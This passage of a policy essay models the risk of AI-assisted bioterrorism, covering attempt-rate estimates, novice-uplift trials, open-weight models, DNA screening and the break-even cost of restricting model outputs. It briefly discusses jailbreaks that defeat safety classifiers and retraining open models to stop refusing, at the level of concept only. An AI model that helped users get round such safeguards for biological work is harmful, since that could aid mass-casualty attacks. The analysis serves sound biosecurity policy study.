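Other mismatches are not mistakes. Righetti runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for every factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. He reports the middle result, which for the yearly chance of an attack is 0.35 per cent for biologists, 0.1 per cent for graduates and 0.05 per cent for everyone else. These add up to 0.5 per cent, but his middle result for all three groups together is 1 per cent.

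When a quantity is usually small and occasionally very large, the medians of the parts can add up to much less than the median of the whole. Suppose that each of two groups has a 60 per cent chance of making one attack and a 40 per cent chance of making ten. The median for each group is one, so the medians add up to two. But there is only a 36 per cent chance that both groups make just one attack, so the median for the two together is 11.

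The difference matters most for deaths. Multiplying a 0.15 per cent chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. The 2.5 million is roughly the mean of his range for deaths, while the 2,000 is the simulation's median result. He calls the 2,000 "expected deaths", a term that normally refers to the mean.

As with attempts, the mean is much higher than the median. If the results follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve for quantities that vary by multiples), his published ranges imply a mean of 8,000 or 9,000 deaths a year now and perhaps 60,000 to 80,000 with AI, compared with the 14,000 he reports with AI. These means are rough because they depend on the far end of the curve, where there is the least evidence. But a government that treated his medians as means could underestimate the harm by a factor of four or more.

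### How wide the ranges are

Righetti's 90 per cent range for the present risk of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year, or between one every 5,000 years and one every 70 years or so. With AI, the range is 0.15 to nearly 13 per cent a year, or between one about every 670 years and one every eight years. The range for deaths is 146 to 35,000 a year at present and about 1,200 to 305,000 with AI.

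The overlap between the ranges does not mean that AI might make no difference, because much of the uncertainty is about things that affect both results, above all how many people would try. If the attempt rate is ten times lower than Righetti thinks, both risk estimates are too high by the same factor, and AI still multiplies the risk by about seven. In his model, AI never lowers the risk, but it is unclear whether the increase is large enough to worry about, since it could be anywhere from a tenth of a percentage point to more than ten.

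He asked six experts and five superforecasters to review the model in March and April 2025. He suggested that they spend about five hours on it and paid the experts $1,000 and the forecasters $400. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent at present (range 0.01 to 1) and 0.6 per cent with AI (range 0.1 to 3.3). Their figures for deaths were 2,000 at present and 8,000 with AI.

These medians are close to Righetti's own, but this is only modest support for the estimates because the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered. He acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Individual reviewers also disagreed much more than the medians suggest, and for some factors one reviewer's entire 90 per cent range lay above another's.

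The reviewers disagreed with him on a few points. The forecasters' range for graduates' attempt rate was about three times as high as his. Both groups thought the chance of an attack becoming an epidemic would depend on the attacker's training, whereas he uses 20 per cent for everyone. If novices' attacks are less likely to spread, as seems plausible, helping novices adds less risk than his model predicts.

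The experts' answers also show that a group's median estimate of deaths may have little to do with its median estimate of risk, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. With AI, the experts' median estimate of the risk of an epidemic tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent a year, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

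### Two other ways to multiply people by danger

Sorting people into three groups hides the large differences in ability within each. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) instead places all actors on one continuous scale of power and requires each to pass a series of separate steps. It assumes that the number of actors falls steeply as power rises. It also assumes that the chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve, which is low for weak actors, rises quickly in the middle and levels off for strong ones.

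The more steps an attack requires, the more it favours strong actors over weak ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing any one step, and a thousand strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance. With five steps, 10 weak actors and about 590 strong ones succeed; with three, 1,000 weak actors and about 730 strong ones do. Removing two steps therefore makes weak actors the majority of those who succeed, even though they are no better at the remaining steps.

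That is much like the shift from biologists to novices in Righetti's model. It also means a technology can change who is likely to attack without changing anyone's motives.

Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson recognised that one step much harder than the rest might overturn their conclusion about who is most dangerous. (Montague says they concluded that weak actors pose most of the danger, but their abstract says a powerful actor would be the likelier culprit unless there are few steps.) If beginners have a one in a thousand chance at the hardest step and a 90 per cent chance at each of three others, a model that makes the three others certain raises their overall chance of success by only about 37 per cent. Making the hardest step as easy as the others would raise it 900-fold. An AI model that does well on most tests of biological knowledge may therefore add little risk, as long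 as it does not help with whatever stops beginners now.

Sotos (2017), published in a journal as *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), uses a much simpler calculation. It has only two factors, the number of people able to end civilisation, *E*, and each person's chance of doing so in a given year, *P*. The probability that civilisation survives *t* years is about e^(−*EPt*), so its median survival time is about 0.7/(*EP*). Sotos estimates *E* from the number of authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and gets a median of decades to centuries, even with values for human psychology that he considers optimistic.

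Under the formula, *P* has to be very small for civilisation to last. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could now make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles. If each of them could end civilisation, and had a one in 13 million chance of doing so each year, civilisation's median survival time would be a century. The chance of having survived halves with each median survival time, so after 80 of them only about one civilisation in 10^24 would remain. Sotos offers this as a reason why we see no sign of other civilisations in space.

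This conclusion assumes that a single successful attack is enough to end civilisation, an assumption Righetti does not share. His central values imply about one attack in 130 years, or a median wait of about 90 years by Sotos's formula. But in Righetti's model, four out of five attacks never become epidemics, and the rest kill 2.5 million people on average. The median wait for an epidemic is around 450 years, and that epidemic would probably kill fewer people than COVID-19 did.

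The formula also holds *E* and *P* constant, but *E* depends on technology and *P* depends on who is in the group. People who have published biomedical papers are a reasonable stand-in for people with the skill, but the number of papers they have written does not show how many of them want to kill.

### Questions to put to any such estimate

The factors may not all describe the same people. Righetti bases his attempt rates partly on American crimes, but most of the group he applies them to lives elsewhere, where public mass shootings, for example, are much rarer. If Americans made attempts at his rates and people elsewhere at a fifth of those rates, the headcount would fall from 2.6 a year to about 1.1.

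Each success rate should apply to the people who have passed the earlier stages and to the amount of time they would really spend. An average across all terrorists, or across volunteers in a trial, may be too high or too low for them.

If the estimate includes an effect of AI, it should separate the increase due to greater skill from the increase due to more people trying, so that readers can remove the second part and see what is left. It also helps to know whether people who are already able to attack make up a large part of the total, since a restriction aimed at beginners would do little about them.

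It helps to know whether the final figure is a median or a mean, and how many events the estimate implies should already have happened. An author who predicts 80 attempts in 30 years should be able to explain why so few are on record. It also helps to recalculate the answer with an attempt rate ten times higher and ten times lower, since either is possible with a range as wide as Righetti's. A policy that makes sense only at the central value does not account for that uncertainty.

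## What restricting model outputs would change

Restricting what a model will say prevents an epidemic only if the person asking would have tried to cause one, would have succeeded because of the model, and can't get the same help elsewhere. The expected number of deaths that a restriction prevents in a year is

deaths prevented = *N* × *u* × *s* × *c* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of motivated novices who would try in a year if an AI model would help them, and *u* is how many percentage points the withheld help would add to their chance of success in the laboratory. *s* is the share who can neither get round the restriction nor find a substitute, *c* is the chance that a finished virus leads to an epidemic, and *D* is the average number of deaths in an epidemic. In Righetti's model, novices who have made a virus get past the obstacles outside the laboratory 26 per cent of the time, and 20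 per cent of attacks become epidemics, so *c* is about 5 per cent. *D* is 2.5 million in the same model.

For science graduates, Righetti's model puts *N* at 1.2 a year worldwide, compared with 0.6 attempts at present.

### How much a model helps a beginner

The largest laboratory test of uplift is the Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were novices recruited around Boston, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for parts of building a virus. Righetti is one of the paper's senior authors,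 and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help with some of the work. About 69 per cent of the people who had them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, and the interval is also consistent with no effect or with reduced success.

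So few people finished that the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Its designers had assumed that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is more informative about large effects, because a standard 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with a model to 7 points better (calculated from the published counts). The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not give these volunteers the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario.

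The participants were also far more persistent than Righetti expects would-be attackers to be. They received hourly pay, and 84 per cent came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and half the participants had a background in biology. A disturbed loner would probably do worse than these participants, with or without a model.

The trial is much weaker evidence about newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND have since reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). In the original analysis of a DNA assembly task, 56 people in the model group had asked for the right materials but only 12 had succeeded, which made a lack of hands-on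 skill look like the obstacle. The review found that many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded.

The models had often given bad advice at a step that needs no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Sixty people got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had used a workable plan and 41 per cent had succeeded, 25 would have finished the task, about twice as many as did. Better advice at this step would probably have helped less than that, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, the calculation suggests that a repeat of the trial with current models could find a good deal more uplift.

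Tests that involve no laboratory work already show large gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with models scored 28 per cent on SecureBio's virology test, ahead of the experts' 22 per cent. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own, so the novices were evidently getting only part of what the models could offer. In Anthropic's trial of planning, described in its February 2026 risk report, people who had two days and Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for people with only the internet, though every participant made critical errors.

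None of these results can go straight into the formula, because *u* counts finished viruses and the tests count correct answers. Researchers disagree about how much the difference matters. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on beginners' lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, which advises Anthropic on its threat models, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory work. That experience is a good basis for judging which skills are hard, but it can't replace watching beginners try. The virologists who predicted the Active Site results greatly overestimated how well beginners would do.

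On the other side, Righetti cites a 2024 review by Aidan Peppin and colleagues as an example of work that treats the whole discussion as speculative. Peppin and colleagues wanted a sound account of how AI would add to the risk and a reliable way to test it, and they thought the models of the time posed no immediate danger. The Active Site trial partly provided such a test, and its result was closer to their view than to the forecasters'. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about repeats of the trial, and the median prediction was that 7 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. That would be slow progress, but the forecasters had just learned that their previous predictions were too high and may have overcorrected.

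No published laboratory trial of novices seems to have used 2026 models yet, so the uplift from current models could be close to zero or above ten points. Trials are also slow. The Active Site results appeared six months after the work ended, and by then the companies had released better models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

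### Finding the help elsewhere

Someone willing to work on a virus for a month would presumably spend an afternoon looking for a chatbot that will help. If four of five equally good models refuse and the fifth does not, the four refusals mainly stop people who don't keep looking. One company's restriction is therefore much more effective if the others have one too, which gives Amodei a reason to want legislation even if it also suits his business.

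Restrictions are currently uneven. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that experts who test models for AI companies got detailed answers from several widely available chatbots, and that one expert compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. If they are right, blocking those answers would prevent little harm.

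Open-weight models are a more lasting problem. Their developers publish them for anyone to download and run, so no company can block an answer or notice a pattern of questions, and users can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing. These models have tended to trail the best closed ones by months, so restricting closed models withholds only the extra help they give beyond open ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best closed model would raise a graduate's chance of success from 1 to 11 per cent and the best open one would raise it to 9. For anybody able to run the open model, restricting the closed one withholds two percentage points instead of ten, so five times as many motivated novices would be needed to justify the same expense.

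Restricting closed models delays the spread of any particular ability only until open models catch up, though it keeps withholding newer abilities as long as closed models keep improving. If open models take six months to catch up, Righetti's figure of 1.2 graduates a year implies 0.6 attempts during the delay. At the values used below, the delay would avoid about 7,800 expected deaths, counted once for each such advance. That is worth having, particularly if governments use the time to introduce protections that work whichever model an attacker uses.

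Some people will also keep using a restricted model and try to get round the restriction. Anthropic expects non-experts to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks (techniques for defeating the safeguards) that work on nearly any question without making the answers worse. Suppose a novice needs 50 answers and a classifier blocks one in ten. If the blocks were independent and final, only about one novice in 200 would get all 50. More would succeed in practice, because people can rephrase a question or manage without an answer, and a jailbreak that works once often works again. So the value of *s* depends heavily on whether a good jailbreak becomes public.

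Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a report of a new jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month have been looking for them since May 2025. It says it does not know whether a novice could get enough help from a single session, and that it would be less confident in its safeguards if a novice could. Nobody has measured *s* for determined users, and those who quietly switched to another model would be hard to count.

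### Barriers outside the model

Anyone building a virus also needs materials, and some companies that make DNA to order check what their customers request. Unlike output restrictions, these checks can stop someone who used an open-weight model or no model at all.

American law did not require DNA screening in February 2026, when Transformer reviewed the rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. President Trump rescinded it and issued an order that would have covered other researchers too, but the deadline for a new framework passed without one. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had just introduced a bill to require screening. In September, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American protection.

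Batalis thinks that closing such basic gaps would bring "the most bang for our buck". Manheim agrees that the vast majority of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. The formula partly supports them, because its factors multiply. If compulsory screening stopped half of all novices, it would halve the deaths from attacks that a model made possible, and therefore also the deaths that an output restriction could prevent. Better screening therefore weakens the case for an expensive restriction.

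Manheim would nevertheless restrict models more severely than the companies do. He suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of their training data, which would make them less useful for some research but "very hard to misuse". A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that a model never acquired. But every user of that model would lose access to that knowledge, including researchers whom a company could otherwise have exempted. Amodei also supports compulsory screening, as a complement to safeguards on models.

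### Skilled attackers

In Righetti's scenario, AI also doubles trained biologists' chance of making a virus. A restriction designed for novices could fail to prevent this, because a biologist's questions look legitimate and a biologist may have an exemption.

With Righetti's attempt rates, a restriction that blocked all help to graduates and untrained people but none to biologists would still remove 88 per cent of the attacks that AI adds. Biologists would carry out 86 per cent of the attacks that remained. With the survey's attempt rates, under which biologists are a hundred times as likely to try as other people, the restriction would remove only about half of the added attacks. The case for concentrating on novices therefore depends on how likely biologists are to attempt an attack, which is one of the least certain numbers in the model.

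The known cases also involve scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five biological cases, all involving researchers. The company responded by banning accounts and strengthening its safeguards. Its head of threat intelligence called the situation "incredibly nuanced" in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. According to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not tell whether the work was legitimate, because the research behind a vaccine can also help someone engineer a pathogen.

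None of the five looks like a motivated novice. That is little evidence that novices are absent, since Anthropic chose its most notable cases and would be unlikely to include a beginner whose crude question was refused. But it suggests that a company's hardest decisions will be about people who already have some skill. These people may also have more to gain than novices as models improve. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI systems that run software on their own let experts test many more designs than before.

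### The break-even number

The break-even number is the smallest number of motivated novices a year at which a restriction prevents more harm than it costs. It is easiest to work out for science graduates, using the ten-point uplift in Righetti's scenario. One graduate who tries with a model's help, and would otherwise have had to manage without it, adds

0.10 × 0.26 × 0.2 × 2.5 million = 13,000 expected deaths.

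This is an average over many failures and very few disasters. More than 99 in 100 of these people would cause no epidemic even with the extra help.

Comparing the deaths with a cost requires putting a dollar value on a life. At $8.75 million, close to the value implied when Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, 13,000 deaths come to $114 billion. A restriction that cost $1 billion a year and always worked would therefore pay for itself if it stopped one such graduate every 114 years. If it worked only a tenth of the time, there would have to be one such graduate every 11 years for it to pay for itself.

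The next table varies the assumptions. The last two columns give the break-even number, in motivated graduates a year.

| Assumptions | Expected deaths per graduate | Restriction always works | Restriction works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 13,000 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Only people who last three months gain anything | 4,200 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Uplift is 0.4 points (a 1.4-fold gain on 1%) | 520 | 0.2 | 2 |
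| The average epidemic kills 500,000 | 2,600 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| The restriction costs $10 billion a year | 13,000 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| The last three changes together | 104 | 11 | 110 |

The central estimates of how many graduates worldwide would make an attempt each year were 0.01 from beliefs, 0.04 to 0.2 from recorded attempts, 0.6 in Righetti's model and 2 in the survey. All of these apply where models give little help, so more graduates may try if they have a good model.

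With the starting values, a restriction that always works passes on all of these estimates, though only just on the lowest, so the exact number of motivated novices doesn't affect the decision. If the restriction works a tenth of the time, it passes on Righetti's estimate and the survey's, fails on the one from beliefs, and could pass or fail on the one from recorded attempts, so a better count could change the decision. In the last row, the restriction fails on all of them by a wide margin, so the count again hardly matters.

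Amodei fears "potentially a large number" of malicious people, but his case for restrictions therefore doesn't require that many. If models give a ten-point uplift, one serious graduate a decade is enough to justify an expensive restriction that doesn't stop everyone. So a sceptic can't refute the case just by showing that such people are very rare. They would do better to show that the uplift is small or that novices can easily find a substitute for the models.

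The starting values leave out some factors that would raise the benefit and others that would lower it. Righetti's model also includes people without science degrees, and protecting against them adds nearly a third to the benefit. An epidemic would also do economic damage. Anthropic cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that COVID-19 would reduce output by $13.8 trillion. But $8.75 million is the value of a life in a rich country, and most victims of a worldwide epidemic would live in poorer ones. At $1 million a life, every break-even number in the table would be almost nine times as high. Many people would object to valuing lives by income, but a government that spends on health abroad has cheaper ways to save lives.

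### The cost to researchers

The $1 billion is only an illustration, and running classifiers would be part of the true cost. If half a million researchers each lost 20 hours a year to refusals and workarounds, and their time were worth $100 an hour, the lost time alone would cost $1 billion a year.

Slower medical research could do much more harm. According to SFist, some scientists told the New York Times that tighter limits on models' biological abilities could hold back medical advances, including drug discovery. Brian Hie of Stanford has used an AI system to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He says newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer, but might also produce new toxins. If one motivated graduate tries every ten years, a perfect restriction saves an average of 1,300 lives a year at the starting values. Even if the restriction itself were free,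 it would do more harm than good if it delayed new treatments enough to cause more than 1,300 deaths a year. For a restriction that works a tenth of the time, the threshold would be 130 deaths a year.

Nobody has a good estimate of such delays. They depend mostly on how many harmless questions the restriction blocks, and the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A system that does not identify its users will turn away some legitimate ones and help some dangerous ones. The paper proposes deciding access by the user's verified identity.

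Anthropic already exempts some users from its classifiers after checking them by hand. According to its risk report, one large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and other exemptions cover a few hundred people. Government users with American security clearances can also use models without the classifiers. This protects much of the most valuable research with little downside, but students and small laboratories are less likely than a large company to get through such a process.

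Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon. Google DeepMind will consider giving the lab trusted access to its models.

Verified access is well suited to keeping out novices, who by definition lack a laboratory and a professional record. It does much less to stop a skilled insider such as Bruce Ivins, who would presumably have qualified for access.

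### The people behind the thresholds

AI companies decide when to apply their strictest biological safeguards based on what a model could help a particular kind of person do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework rates a model "High" in biology if it can give novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer.

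Anthropic has two thresholds. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, produce known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, and concerns better-resourced teams with expert support. So the people "High" and CB-1 cover are roughly Righetti's science graduates, who are more capable than the disturbed loners in Amodei's essay.

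These thresholds specify uplift but not how many people would use the help, so a company could reach one even in a world with no motivated novices. Anthropic comes closest to addressing this in its risk report, which argues that the expected harm is substantial "even if the overall rate of attempts is relatively small". The break-even calculation supports that, provided the uplift is large and the safeguards work reasonably often. But Anthropic cites Righetti's assessment for its statement that AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks, so it is relying on attempt rates that are mostly one researcher's judgement. It also acknowledges uncertainty about attackers' characteristics and skills.

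Righetti concludes that his scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he gives as $100 billion. He multiplies deaths by likelihood, which depends on how many people try. With the middle estimate from beliefs instead of his own rates, the same gain in capability would add about 530 expected deaths a year, or $5 billion. A single epidemic would cause more than $100 billion in harm on either estimate. Whether a model counts as a severe danger can therefore depend on whether the company considers the worst plausible event or the average year.

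Recent laws do not settle the number either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, including by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks, but the law does not list answers they must block. The law excludes information that is already public in a similar form, so only uplift counts. But other AI models do not count as a public source, so a company can't excuse its model by pointing to an open-weight one that gives the same answer. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models similarly asks developers who sign it to consider whether a model would significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors.

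Gounder goes further and says there are no legal guardrails, since Anthropic blocked the five scientists voluntarily. That is too strong a claim about the law in general, but neither the Californian act nor the European code would clearly have required the company to block them.

### Forecasts with and without safeguards

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With compulsory DNA screening and safeguards on the models, the estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent.

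The experts therefore expected the two measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Cutting the annual chance of an event that kills at least 100,000 people by 1.1 percentage points would save at least 1,100 lives a year on average, worth nearly $10 billion at $8.75 million each. But the combined estimate does not separate the effect of the models' safeguards from that of screening.

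Models now seem to have reached the level in the question, since their scores on the virology test match those of top human teams. Yet the later panel surveyed by Parry and colleagues put the risk far below 1.5 per cent. In 2025, when models could already outscore most individual virologists, its median forecast for 2028 was 0.3 per cent, which fell to 0.2 per cent after respondents saw the Active Site results. The panels contained different people, and the later one also counted accidents and outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. But the difference may mean that forecasters trusted test scores less once they had a laboratory trial to compare them with.

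Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk if a new trial found that 25 per cent of novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 per cent of those without. The median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold difference in success rates roughly doubled the estimated risk. If half of participants succeeded, the median was 1.3 per cent. The increase from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent would mean at least 400 more expected deaths a year, a loss valued at about $3.5 billion. A restriction that cost $1 billion would therefore be worthwhile if it prevented the whole increase, but not if it prevented only a tenth of it.
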